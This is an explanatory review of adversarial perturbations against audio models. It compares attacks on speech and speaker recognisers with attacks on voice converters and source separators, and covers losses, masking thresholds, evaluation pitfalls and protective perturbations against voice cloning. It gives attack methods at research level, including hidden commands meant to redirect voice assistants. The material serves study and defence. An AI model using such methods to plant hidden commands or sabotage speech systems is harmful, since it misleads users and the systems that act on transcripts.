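# Adversarial attacks on voice conversion and audio source separation, compared with attacks on speech and speaker recognisers

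## How recognisers, voice converters and source separators work, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed to make a machine-learning model's output wrong while listeners notice little or nothing. The first such work on audio dealt with recognisers, which output text or a label. Speech recognition transcribes words, and speaker verification checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The technique also works on models that output sound. Voice conversion re-renders the words of one recording in another speaker's voice, and source separation splits a mixture into its parts, such as vocals and drums, or the voices of two people talking at once.

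The best-known case is a misheard command. Carlini's *Audio Adversarial Examples* gives two recordings that sound only subtly different. The speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribes one as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the other as "okay google browse to evil dot com". Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, applied the method to voice conversion. They added faint noise to a speaker's recordings, and when listeners judged who was speaking, most of their votes still went to that speaker. When a converter used the altered recordings to imitate the speaker, many votes were for a different person. Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Source Separation*, added barely audible noise to song mixes. The separated vocals were then missing parts of the voice or included sound from other instruments.

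### Recognisers: a long recording in, a few words out

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. The speech attacked in Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) has 16,000 samples per second, so five seconds of it, perhaps a dozen words, is 80,000 numbers. DeepSpeech divides this waveform into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into a short description of its frequencies. A neural network then assigns each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder turns these into a phrase by taking one symbol per frame, merging adjacent repeats and deleting the blanks, so that a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many symbol sequences can produce the same phrase, so the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs.

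This scheme, connectionist temporal classification, is still in use alongside others. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) describes encoder-decoder models such as OpenAI's Whisper, which produce the transcript piece by piece from the encoded audio and the text so far, and newer systems such as Qwen-Audio, which feed encoded speech into a large language model. Transcripts now go straight into voice assistants and note-taking tools, so a wrong transcript can cause a wrong action or a false entry in the minutes.

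Speaker verification compresses audio even further. A speaker encoder reduces each of two recordings to a speaker embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. The system computes how similar the two embeddings are and outputs "same person" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Voice converters also contain a speaker encoder.

### Converters: two recordings in, one out

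The content recording supplies the words or the melody, and the reference recording supplies the voice. (Papers often call these the source and target utterances, which invites confusion, because "target" is also the word for the output that an attacker aims at.) A content encoder extracts what the speaker says and, ideally, drops everything about who is speaking. A speaker encoder reduces the reference recording to an embedding. A decoder combines the two into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy by time and frequency, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. For a content recording t and a reference recording x, the decoder's output is

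F(t, x) = D(C(t), S(x)),

where C is the content encoder, S the speaker encoder and D the decoder.

*Degrading Voice* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how converters cope with damaged input, lists HuBERT as a typical component for content and ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker recognition network, as one for the voice. The decoder is supposed to get all its information about the speaker's identity from S(x), which held 128 numbers in one of the converters that Huang and colleagues attacked and 256 in the other. Changing those few numbers changes the output voice, even if the content recording is unchanged.

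The two converters were "zero-shot" models, which can imitate a speaker who wasn't in their training data from one example of that person's speech. Xu (2026) writes in *Silence-the-Mimic* that such models now need a few seconds of audio. Text-to-speech cloning takes typed text instead of a content recording, but it also needs a recording of the target speaker, so a perturbation that misleads the speaker encoder can disrupt both.

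### Separators: one mixture in, several signals of the same length out

Source separation starts from the assumption that a mixture is a sum of sources:

x(t) = s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + s_N(t).

For speech, *Advances in Speech Separation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for background noise to the formula. *Music-Source-Separation-Training (MSST)* (Solovyev, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) notes that finished songs fit the formula only roughly, because mastering applies nonlinear processing to the whole mix.

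Each output of a source separator is as long as the input. A three-minute stereo song at 44,100 samples per second is about 16 million numbers. A separator that returns vocals, drums, bass and "other" produces about 64 million, and a listener could, in principle, hear an error in any of them. Takahashi and colleagues stress this difference from recognisers, which reduce a large input to a small output and finish by choosing among classes. When the team began its work, it was an open question whether adversarial perturbations would work on a separator.

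Many separators estimate a mask. The model encodes the mixture as a grid W, often a spectrogram, and predicts for each source a second grid M of weights, typically between 0 and 1. It multiplies the two cell by cell and decodes the result:

ŝᵢ = Decoder(Mᵢ ⊙ W).

In the vocal mask, a cell might get a weight near 1 where the singer dominates and one near 0 where the snare drum does. The method is fast and easy to interpret, but its simplest version copies the mixture's phase (the timing of each wave within its cycle) into every output, which limits the quality of separated music.

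Other models skip the mask and produce each source directly, as a waveform or in encoded form. They avoid the phase problem but are harder to train. According to Solovyev and colleagues, the best current music separators are hybrids. HTDemucs runs a waveform branch and a spectrogram branch in parallel, while BS-RoFormer splits the spectrum into bands and predicts flexible transformations that take phase into account. The design affects what an attacker could achieve, because a mask with weights between 0 and 1 can only turn parts of the mixture down, whereas a model that generates its output directly could in principle return sound that was never in the mixture.

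Speech enhancement, or denoising, is source separation in which one voice is wanted and everything else is treated as noise. When a model separates two talkers, its outputs have no natural order, so training has to accept either order. A robustness test has to do the same, or it may count a harmless swap as a failure.

### The perturbation and its limit

Let x be the recording and f the model. The attacker submits

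x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where δ is the perturbation and ε the limit on its size. Under the maximum norm, no single sample may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the total energy of the change. Neither follows human hearing closely, since a loud chorus covers noise that would be obvious in a silent bar. Many audio attacks therefore tie the limit to the masking threshold, the level below which the sound already present hides whatever is added. Some methods apply δ to the spectrogram instead of the waveform, as Huang and colleagues did, and Liu and colleagues place a short adversarial sound in front of the speech instead of adding noise on top of it.

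*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small change can affect a model's output. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the sum by ε·m·n, because all the small effects point the same way. With random noise of the same strength, the effects mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size, the noise typically changes the sum by ε·m·√n, so for one second of speech (n = 16,000) the computed perturbation is about 126 times as effective.

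Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more complex than a single weighted sum, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. As evidence, they cited the success of their fast attack on image classifiers. The arithmetic also helps to explain why a model that handles street noise well can still fail against an adversarial perturbation. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) notes that Whisper copes well with natural noise but remains highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

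### How to find δ

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the recording to reduce a loss L that measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. The next section covers which loss suits which system. The gradient ∇L gives, for each audio sample in the recording, the direction of change that would raise L and how fast L would rise. To compute the gradient, the attacker differentiates through the whole model, including the step that turns the waveform into frequencies.

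Gradient descent takes many small steps against the gradient. It usually charges a price λ for loudness:

δ ← δ − α ∇[L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖²],

with α as the step size. Takahashi and colleagues ran 300 such steps, Huang and colleagues 1,500, and Carlini and Wagner up to 5,000.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. It looks only at the sign of the gradient and moves every sample by the full allowance:

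δ = −ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The original formula has a plus sign, because its loss is the classifier's own training loss, which the attacker wants to raise.

Projected gradient descent repeats the signed step with a smaller α and, after each step, brings the result back inside the limit:

δ ← Π(δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ))).

Under the maximum norm, the projection Π clips every sample of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this search from many random starting points and found that it kept ending at similar loss values. They took this as a sign that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better, though the evidence came from image classifiers. Huang and colleagues instead write δ = ε·tanh(w) and search over w, which keeps the perturbation within ε because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

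An attacker who wants to push a separator's output away from its own clean output must start the search at a small random perturbation of the original recording. At δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and their squared distance is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

All three formulas need the model's gradient. With white-box access the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient, as anyone can with open-source software. Grey-box access means knowing the architecture but not the weights, and black-box access means knowing neither. Without the gradient, the attacker usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model that is available, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model. Takahashi and colleagues expected better transfer with grey-box access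 because two models with the same architecture should have similar gradients. Song and colleagues also describe gradient-free attacks on voice converters, which estimate a useful direction by search.

These labels do not always match the experiment. Huang and colleagues report black-box results, but for one of their two converters they trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim and changed only the initialisation. By the definitions above, that is a grey-box test, which is easier than a black-box one.

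An untargeted attack succeeds with any sufficiently wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner had little interest in untargeted attacks on speech recognition, since making a system write "sentense" for "sentence" gains an attacker almost nothing. Against voice cloning, an untargeted attack is often enough, because the speaker only needs the copy to sound like somebody else. Xu still steers the embedding towards a particular other speaker, because the protected recordings sounded better that way. A targeted attack on a speech enhancer would change the words. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the example of a hearing aid or telephone system that outputs a sentence with a different meaning from the one spoken.

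### Saboteurs, protectors and cloners

The mathematics of a perturbation is the same whether the aim is to harm or to protect. A saboteur perturbs audio so that a system fails its user. For example, a hearing aid garbles a sentence, or a lyrics transcriber that relies on separated vocals breaks down. A protector adds a protective perturbation to recordings of their own voice or music before publishing them, so that others cannot clone or separate them. A cloner is a person who tries to copy a voice without permission.

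The term "attacker" refers to different people in different papers. Huang and colleagues use "attack" for what the protector does, while Xu uses "attacker" for the person who clones the voice. A high "attack success rate" can therefore be good or bad for the speaker, depending on the paper. Xu's scenario also includes a verifier, such as a voice login, that should reject the clone.

Another difference is that a saboteur may be able to study the system before attacking it, while a protector has to act before the cloner does. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) describes a defender who alters recordings before uploading them to social media. The protector can't change the file after that, but a cloner can process it before cloning the voice and can choose any model, including one released years later. White-box results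 therefore overstate how well protective perturbations work, because they assume the cloner uses the model that the protector prepared for.

An attack on voice conversion makes the converter itself fail. In a related line of work, the converter works properly and the attacker uses it to attack another system. Attackers can use converted speech to fool a speaker verification system, or alter it further to evade a spoofing detector, a model that tells artificial speech from natural speech. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Voice Conversion Against Neural Spoofing Detectors*, did the latter with a network that post-processes a converter's output. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* uses voice conversion to generate attacks on speech recognisers.

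### The measures

The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) compares the power of the wanted signal s with the power of the error e, in decibels:

SDR = 10 · log₁₀(Σs² / Σe²).

A higher SDR means that a signal is closer to its reference. Researchers use it to compare the separated vocals with the true vocals, where an attack should lower it, and the perturbed song with the original, where a high value means a quiet perturbation. In their main comparisons, Takahashi and colleagues kept the noise about 37 dB below the music, which is roughly 1/5,000 of the music's power (10^3.7 ≈ 5,000) and 1.4% of its amplitude (the square root of the power ratio). Solovyev and colleagues note that SDR gives more weight to low frequencies, changes when only the volume changes and does not always match listeners' judgements. A scale-invariant version (SI-SDR) removes the volume problem.

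The signal-to-noise ratio is the same kind of power ratio, with the added noise in place of the error. Decibel figures from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording and report a negative number, so their −31 dB is not equivalent to a signal-to-noise ratio of 31 dB.

Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. It can exceed 100% because of the insertions. Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) predicts how understandable speech is, on a scale from 0 to 1, by correlating short segments of it with a clean version.

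Speaker verification accuracy is the share of converted recordings that a verification model accepts as the original speaker, so someone protecting a voice wants it to be low. It depends on the verification model and the threshold. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 5.6%. They also tested the altered reference recordings, for which the score should stay high, because a perturbation is not useful if it destroys the speaker's voice in the recording it protects.

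Listening tests check whether people can hear the perturbation. In an ABX test, a listener hears a reference and two clips, A and B, and says which clip matches the reference. Takahashi and colleagues used the original song as the reference; one clip was identical to it and the other was perturbed. A score near 50% means the listeners were guessing.

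## Setting the goal: a wrong label, a different voice or a spoiled signal

The formulas for computing a perturbation all contain a loss L, and they produce a perturbation even when L is a poor measure of the attacker's goal. An attacker of a recogniser can usually reuse its training loss, which falls as the correct transcript becomes more probable, by substituting a different transcript. An attacker of a converter or a separator first has to decide what counts as a bad recording and then find a way to measure it numerically.

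### The recogniser attack as a baseline

Carlini and Wagner set up their attack on DeepSpeech as

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with ℓ(x + δ, t) = −log Pr(t | x + δ).

Here t is the phrase the attacker wants, and c sets how much noise the attacker will accept to get it. The perturbation also had to stay below a maximum level. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered that level and searched again, until they found no solution. An attack counted as successful only if the transcription matched the phrase exactly. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. Each extra character in the phrase required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder.

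Their improved attack exploits the decision boundary, the line at which one output gives way to another. Suppose the attacker wants "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX". The training loss keeps rewarding a more confident "A", although only the "X" has to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore switched to a loss that measures, frame by frame, how far the strongest rival symbol is ahead of the wanted one:

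ℓ = max(strongest rival − wanted symbol, 0).

Once the target symbol is the most likely one in a frame, its loss is zero and the attacker stops adding noise to strengthen it. This reduced the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB, less than half the earlier peak amplitude. However, the quieter attack reliably produced the exact phrase only with a decoder that picks the most likely symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares many possible alignments often returned a close but not identical phrase.

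Attacks on speaker verification work the same way, with a speaker in place of the transcript. The attacker changes the similarity between two embeddings until it crosses the system's threshold. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) measures the effect by the equal error rate, which a successful attack raises. This is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

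Other teams soon extended the method to other recognisers. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and succeeded in up to 98% of cases. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Google's Lingvo and obtained the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

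Newer recognisers are still vulnerable. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, attacked four types of recogniser, including Whisper, with a different target sentence for each recording. The word error rate against the target sentence was at or near zero for most models and about 10% at worst. But changing the number format could disrupt the attack. When one version of Whisper ran with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, that error rate rose from zero to 79%. An attack computed for three number formats at once still succeeded every time in the team's tests.

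Untargeted attacks now work with less information too. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to guess the coming words so that they could attack speech before hearing it. This raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63%. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, speech perturbed using Whisper-small caused a word error rate of 52.96% on the much larger Whisper-large.

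### Without a decision boundary, damage comes by degrees

Besides the size of the output, Takahashi and colleagues name two differences between a separator and a recogniser. A separator's layers may compress the sound and then expand it back to full resolution, whereas a classifier's layers typically only compress it. A separator also doesn't have to end with a softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities for a fixed set of classes. The lack of a softmax matters most to an attacker, because a model that doesn't choose among classes has no decision boundary.

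In a toy example, a recogniser adds up 1,000 samples, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. One recording has a total of +0.5. The attacker changes every sample by the same tiny amount, always in the direction that lowers the total. A second model uses the same sum to produce one sample of output sound, whose correct value is 0.5.

| Change per input sample | Recogniser's score | Recogniser's answer | Error in the output sound |
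|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | yes | 0 |
| 0.0001 | +0.4 | yes | 0.1 |
| 0.0004 | +0.1 | yes | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.5 | no | 1.0 |

A change of 0.0004 doesn't affect the recogniser's answer, but it causes an error of 0.4 in the output sound, nearly as large as the correct value. The recogniser fails only when the change exceeds 0.0005, and then it fails completely. For a recording that scored +5, it would withstand changes up to ten times as large. The sound-producing model has no such margin, because its error depends only on the size of the change.

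The example overstates the attacker's power in one respect. A real separator produces millions of output samples, each with its own weights, and one perturbation usually can't shift every sample in its worst direction at once.

Theoretical work on classification and regression (predicting numbers instead of classes) draws the same contrast. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies which inputs lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to flip their labels, and how common they are. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that regression has no natural margin, so the attacker makes the output change as much as possible. Its experiments attacked autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it, and models that colour black-and-white images. According to *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*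 (2018), we should expect any change in the input to change the output somewhat. A defence that guarantees the same output for every small perturbation therefore makes sense for a recogniser but would need modification for a separator.

Anyone testing a separator must therefore define how much damage counts as success. The test also needs a control, because even harmless noise would show up in the output. Takahashi and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the clean separated vocals, which lowered the SDR by less than 0.05 dB. Any larger loss under attack therefore had to come from the model's response to the noise.

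#### An attack that needs no label

Takahashi and colleagues computed the perturbation by solving

maximise d(f(x + δ), f(x)), with the size of δ limited,

where d is a distance between two signals. The reference is f(x), the model's own output for the unaltered song. The attacker doesn't need the original vocal track, which usually only the producers have, or any of the data on which the developers trained the separator. By contrast, Xie and colleagues trained their attack on recordings with correct transcripts.

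The shortcut counts any large change in the output as damage, even an improvement. If the vocals separated from the unaltered song still contain some drums, an output without them would also be far from the reference. Takahashi and colleagues therefore used the model's output to compute the perturbation but the true vocals to score the result. Anyone judging a robustness test should check that it was also scored against the true sources.

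#### Models with a narrow stage inside

Voice converters fall between recognisers and separators. They output sound, so the copy can resemble the speaker more or less closely. But they represent the speaker with a short embedding, which makes attacking them much like attacking speaker verification. Researchers also reintroduce a decision boundary when they use a verification model to judge the copies. A copy that scores just below the threshold counts as a success for the protector, even if it sounds almost the same as one just above.

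Speech translation is closer still to the recogniser case. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that can turn speech in one language into speech in another. These models generate translated text as an intermediate step and base the spoken output on it. The attackers therefore chose a sentence, such as "Are you insane?", and optimised the perturbation until the text decoder produced it, with no need for a loss on the audio. The narrowest stage inside a model can matter more to the design of an attack or test than whether the model outputs text or audio.

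### Choosing a loss for sound

#### Distance between output signals

The obvious way to compare two outputs is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between them. It takes little compute, has a simple gradient and works for any kind of audio. Takahashi and colleagues used it, although their method also works with absolute differences or a scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio.

SDR compares signals sample by sample, which is not how people hear. Delaying a 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds, or half a cycle, puts every peak where a trough used to be. The error then has twice the tone's amplitude and four times its power, so the SDR is −6 dB, which is worse than the 0 dB for silence. A listener would hear no difference between the delayed tone and the original.

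Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, ran into a related problem when they attacked speech denoisers by maximising squared error. The attacks often reached a large error by getting the model to leave the background noise in. The speech was still intelligible, so these attacks failed to silence the speaker.

Both failures arise when the attacker pushes the output away from a reference, because an output can be far from the reference in many harmless ways. Squared error is safer when the attacker pulls the output towards a particular recording, since the error can approach zero only if the model produces that recording. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* uses squared error this way, and the target is either another person's sentence or a different sentence by the same speaker.

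#### Distance between speaker embeddings

For voice conversion, the attacker can ignore the waveform and compare voices. With S as the speaker encoder, an untargeted attack maximises

‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖,

and a targeted one minimises ‖S(x + δ) − S(z)‖, where z is a recording of somebody else. This loss measures what the protector cares about, the identity of the voice. It is also cheap, because the attacker doesn't have to run the rest of the converter. Huang and colleagues tried it alongside two alternatives, which measure the change in the converted spectrogram or in the embedding of the converted speech.

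This method's weakness is that it depends on one encoder, so the perturbation may not work if the cloner's converter uses a different one. A large distance between embeddings also doesn't show whether the copy sounds like a stranger, a damaged version of the speaker or noise. Any of these might satisfy someone protecting a voice, but a researcher comparing two methods should say which one occurred.

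#### An intelligibility score

Schwarzer and colleagues settled on the STOI score for their denoisers. They searched for the perturbation that minimised

STOI(f(x + δ), y),

where y is the clean speech. STOI follows how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls over short stretches, instead of comparing individual samples. The software is open and the score has a usable gradient. In untargeted attacks it agreed well with what the researchers heard.

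It needs the clean speech, which the team had because they mixed the test recordings themselves. An attacker with only a noisy recording would need a substitute, perhaps the denoiser's own clean output. STOI was also less trustworthy in targeted attacks, where the team maximised the output's STOI score against a chosen sentence minus its score against the original one. These attacks seemed to succeed by their scores, but listeners could barely make out the chosen sentence.

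#### A learned quality metric

Schwarzer and colleagues considered three neural-network measures for predicting how people would rate a recording: the quality predictors DNSMOS and NISQA, and Whisper's word error rate. All three were reasonably good at judging finished attacks but poor as losses.

To compute the gradient, the attacker feeds the denoiser's output into the metric network and differentiates through both. The perturbation can then lower the score by spoiling the speech or by making the denoiser emit a sound that fools the metric. The metric is as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as any other network, and fooling it was often easier than spoiling the speech, so speech with a terrible score may still be perfectly clear.

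A speaker encoder is also a learned network, but the same objection doesn't apply when it is part of the converter under attack, because the purpose of the attack is then to fool it. DNSMOS, however, is not part of the denoiser, and a wrong rating from it harms nobody on a phone call.

Even hand-designed quality formulas become less reliable when a system is optimised against them. *The PESQetarian* (2024) warns that training speech enhancers to score well on PESQ, a standard formula for speech quality, can add distortions that PESQ was not designed to penalise. According to *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026), PESQ scores are no longer directly comparable between an enhancer trained with PESQ in its loss and one trained without it. Both findings concern training, where one set of weights has to suit many recordings. An attacker can optimise a single recording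 for thousands of steps, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be milder in attacks.

The remedy is to judge an attack by measures it did not optimise. After optimising STOI, Schwarzer and colleagues computed four other measures and asked 15 audio and multimedia researchers to transcribe some of the clips. Attacks on speech recognisers need less of this, because the attacker wants a particular text and one can check the transcript for it.

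### Limiting what people can hear

Attacks on both recognisers and sound-producing models also need a limit on the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner limited the largest change to any sample, as researchers had done with images. According to Qin and colleagues, this spreads a small amount of noise fairly evenly over the recording, including the pauses.

Xie and colleagues also reject such norms as a poor guide to audibility. They use a signal-to-noise ratio instead, arguing that the ear responds to energy and not to single samples. Schönherr and colleagues had already rejected that ratio because it doesn't represent the noise that people perceive. Their objection is hard to dismiss. At 20 dB, the limit that Xie and colleagues chose, the noise has a hundredth of the power of the speech, but the ratio is the same whether that noise falls under a vowel or in a gap between words.

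#### How to compute a masking threshold

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression relies on this effect to discard parts of a recording that nobody would miss. The attacker uses the same calculation to find room for adding something. Qin and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds of speech) and computed the power at each frequency.
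2. In each window they looked for maskers, the peaks that can hide other sounds. A masker had to be louder than the quietest audible tone at its frequency and be the strongest component in its immediate neighbourhood.
3. Around each masker they drew a threshold that slopes down on both sides, imitating the response of the ear.
4. They combined these curves with the threshold of hearing in silence, which gave one limit θ(k) for each frequency k in each window.

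The attack then pays a penalty wherever the power p(k) of the perturbation exceeds the limit:

penalty = average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

Optimising everything at once did not work well, because a large perturbation is hard to bring below the threshold afterwards. Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that fooled the recogniser, using an ordinary limit on its maximum norm. They then removed that limit and adjusted the perturbation to reduce the penalty for exceeding the threshold. Every 20 steps, they increased the penalty's weight if the attack still worked.

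#### What masking achieves and what it costs

Qin and colleagues asked listeners whether single clips contained any background noise. The listeners reported noise in 19% of the clean clips, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of the attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between the clean clips and the masked attacks was not statistically significant. But when listeners heard the original and the masked version together, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

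Plain norms do no better with music. Takahashi and colleagues compared a Euclidean norm with a short-term power ratio, which measures the noise relative to the loudness of the music at each moment. When the two methods damaged the separated vocals almost equally, listeners could tell the song from its perturbed version 75.9% of the time with the norm and 52.8% with the ratio.

Masking weakens the attack. In one of Schönherr and colleagues' experiments, the word error rate against the attacker's phrase rose from 1.43% with no hearing thresholds to 64.29% with thresholds and a tolerance of 20 dB. Choosing a better moment in the recording for each sound of the target phrase lowered it to 36.43%. With no tolerance, the error rate in their tests on speech exceeded 100%, although a few attacks still worked. The noise was easier to hide in music than in speech, which should help musicians who want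 to protect their songs.

Researchers also enforce the threshold in different ways. Qin and colleagues use a penalty that discourages excess noise without forbidding it. Schönherr and colleagues scale down the gradient wherever the perturbation has little room left. Schwarzer and colleagues clip the perturbation to the threshold after every step. They also lowered the threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter, because listeners in earlier studies had still detected masked attacks. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* instead allows up to 40 dB above the threshold in some tests, with a separate cap on the total energy. Two attacks described as "psychoacoustically masked" can therefore differ by 52 dB in what they permit, so a claim that a perturbation is inaudible needs support from a listening test.

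### Who notices that something went wrong

A recogniser's mistake can stay hidden, because a voice assistant may act on a transcript that nobody sees. A saboteur benefits from this silence.

People usually listen to what a converter or separator produces, so someone who separates a song notices at once if the vocals have gaps in them. This makes it harder to protect a voice from cloning, because a cloner who hears the wrong voice knows the attempt failed and can try again. When separated vocals go straight into another program, no one hears the failure.

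Listeners notice obvious damage, but they may have no reason to doubt a fluent sentence with a false meaning, such as an altered sentence from a hearing aid. In Liu and colleagues' scenario of an attack on live translation at an international conference, delegates hear a normal voice with the wrong message. Only those who understood the original, and so didn't need the translation, could spot the error.

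## Altering a recording so that voice conversion cannot copy the speaker

People who want to protect their voice can alter only the reference recording given to a converter, because the cloner picks the other input, the content recording. The perturbation therefore has to work for any words. Huang and colleagues were the first to try this, and most later methods build on one of the three losses they compared.

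### Three places to measure the change

Let x be the protector's recording, t some content recording and y a recording of another speaker, whose voice the clone should take on instead. As before, S is the speaker encoder and F(t, x) the converted spectrogram, and d is a distance. The end-to-end attack compares the spectrograms that come out of the converter:

minimise d(F(t, x + δ), F(t, y)) − λ · d(F(t, x + δ), F(t, x)).

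The first term pulls the output towards what the converter would produce for the other speaker. The second pushes it away from what the converter would produce for the protector. The embedding attack does the same with the speaker embeddings and ignores the rest of the model:

minimise d(S(x + δ), S(y)) − λ · d(S(x + δ), S(x)).

The feedback attack runs the whole conversion, sends the output back through the speaker encoder and compares the embedding of the converted speech:

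minimise d(S(F(t, x + δ)), S(y)) − λ · d(S(F(t, x + δ)), S(x)).

The embedding attack takes the least computation of the three. Each of its steps runs only through the speaker encoder, while an end-to-end step also runs through the decoder, and a feedback step runs through the encoder, the decoder and then the encoder again. The extra computation is repeated over 1,500 steps per recording. Unlike the embedding attack, the other two also need an example of t, and the cloner will use a different one.

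Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the pull has ten times the weight of the push. With Euclidean distance and λ below 1, no embedding gives a lower loss than S(y), because moving past the target adds more to the loss through the first term than it removes through the second. The push therefore matters only when the limit on δ prevents the embedding from reaching S(y).

### The first test and its trap

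Huang and colleagues attacked two zero-shot converters, AUTOVC and a model by Chou and colleagues that later papers call AdaIN-VC. They took speakers from VCTK, a public collection of English speech, and kept 100 pairs of a reference recording and its conversion. A verification model had accepted each conversion as the original speaker, since the team reasoned that speakers need no protection from unsuccessful clones. They chose speakers of the opposite gender for y. The perturbation could change each spectrogram value by at most 0.075 for AdaIN-VC and 0.05 for AUTOVC.

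In the white-box test, the verifier still accepted nearly all the protected recordings but far fewer of the conversions made from them. The feedback attack worked best on AdaIN-VC. On AUTOVC, only the embedding attack worked well. It was also the fastest, so the team used it for the listening test. At limits of 0.1 or more, the verifier often no longer recognised the speaker even in the protected recordings.

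For the listening test, six people compared each of 50 recordings with its protected version and with the conversions. They marked each pair "same" or "different" and said whether they were sure. The team dropped the two most extreme votes on each pair, leaving 200 per condition. The ranges below cover the white-box test and a test with a surrogate model.

| Compared with the original recording | Vote | AdaIN-VC | AUTOVC |
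|---|---|---|---|
| Protected recording | same speaker, sure | 70–78% | 85–90% |
| Conversion from the protected recording | different speaker, sure | 41–58% | 54–68% |
| Conversion from the unprotected recording | same speaker, sure or unsure | 82% | 27% |

The AdaIN-VC result is sounder than the AUTOVC result, although the second row makes the protection look, wrongly, more successful on AUTOVC. In the third row, only about 27% of votes accepted AUTOVC's unprotected conversions as the same speaker, so most listeners heard a different speaker even when nobody had altered the recording. The verifier had accepted every one of these conversions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it matched human perception poorly. With AdaIN-VC, listeners did recognise the speaker before the protection and often stopped recognising the speaker after it.

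A test of voice protection needs scores for unprotected conversions from both listeners and a verifier, as well as a control with random noise. If researchers keep only conversions that passed without protection, the starting score is 100% and any disturbance can only lower it. In *VoiceCloak*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the random-noise control on a newer converter, without limiting the test to successful conversions in the same way. Random noise alone lowered the acceptance rate from 76% to 55%.

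### From the spectrogram to the waveform

Huang and colleagues perturbed a spectrogram, but people publish sound files, so a vocoder has to turn the altered spectrogram into a waveform. The cloner's converter then computes a new spectrogram from that waveform, and some of the perturbation is lost. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Defense Against Voice Conversion Through Generative Adversarial Network*, also perturbed the spectrogram, but they simulated both conversions while training a network to produce the perturbations.

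In 2023, Li, Ye and colleagues, in *Voice Guard*, avoided the round trip by perturbing the waveform directly. For this they needed the gradient with respect to each audio sample, and common audio software didn't pass gradients through the step that computes the spectrogram. They rewrote that step so that it did. The method, usually written VoiceGuard, then works in two stages:

1. It runs 3,000 steps of the embedding attack, pulling towards the speaker whom a classifier considers least similar to the protector.
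2. It adds a penalty for exceeding the masking threshold and runs 1,500 more steps. It repeats this stage with different weights on the penalty, searching for the largest weight at which the protection still works.

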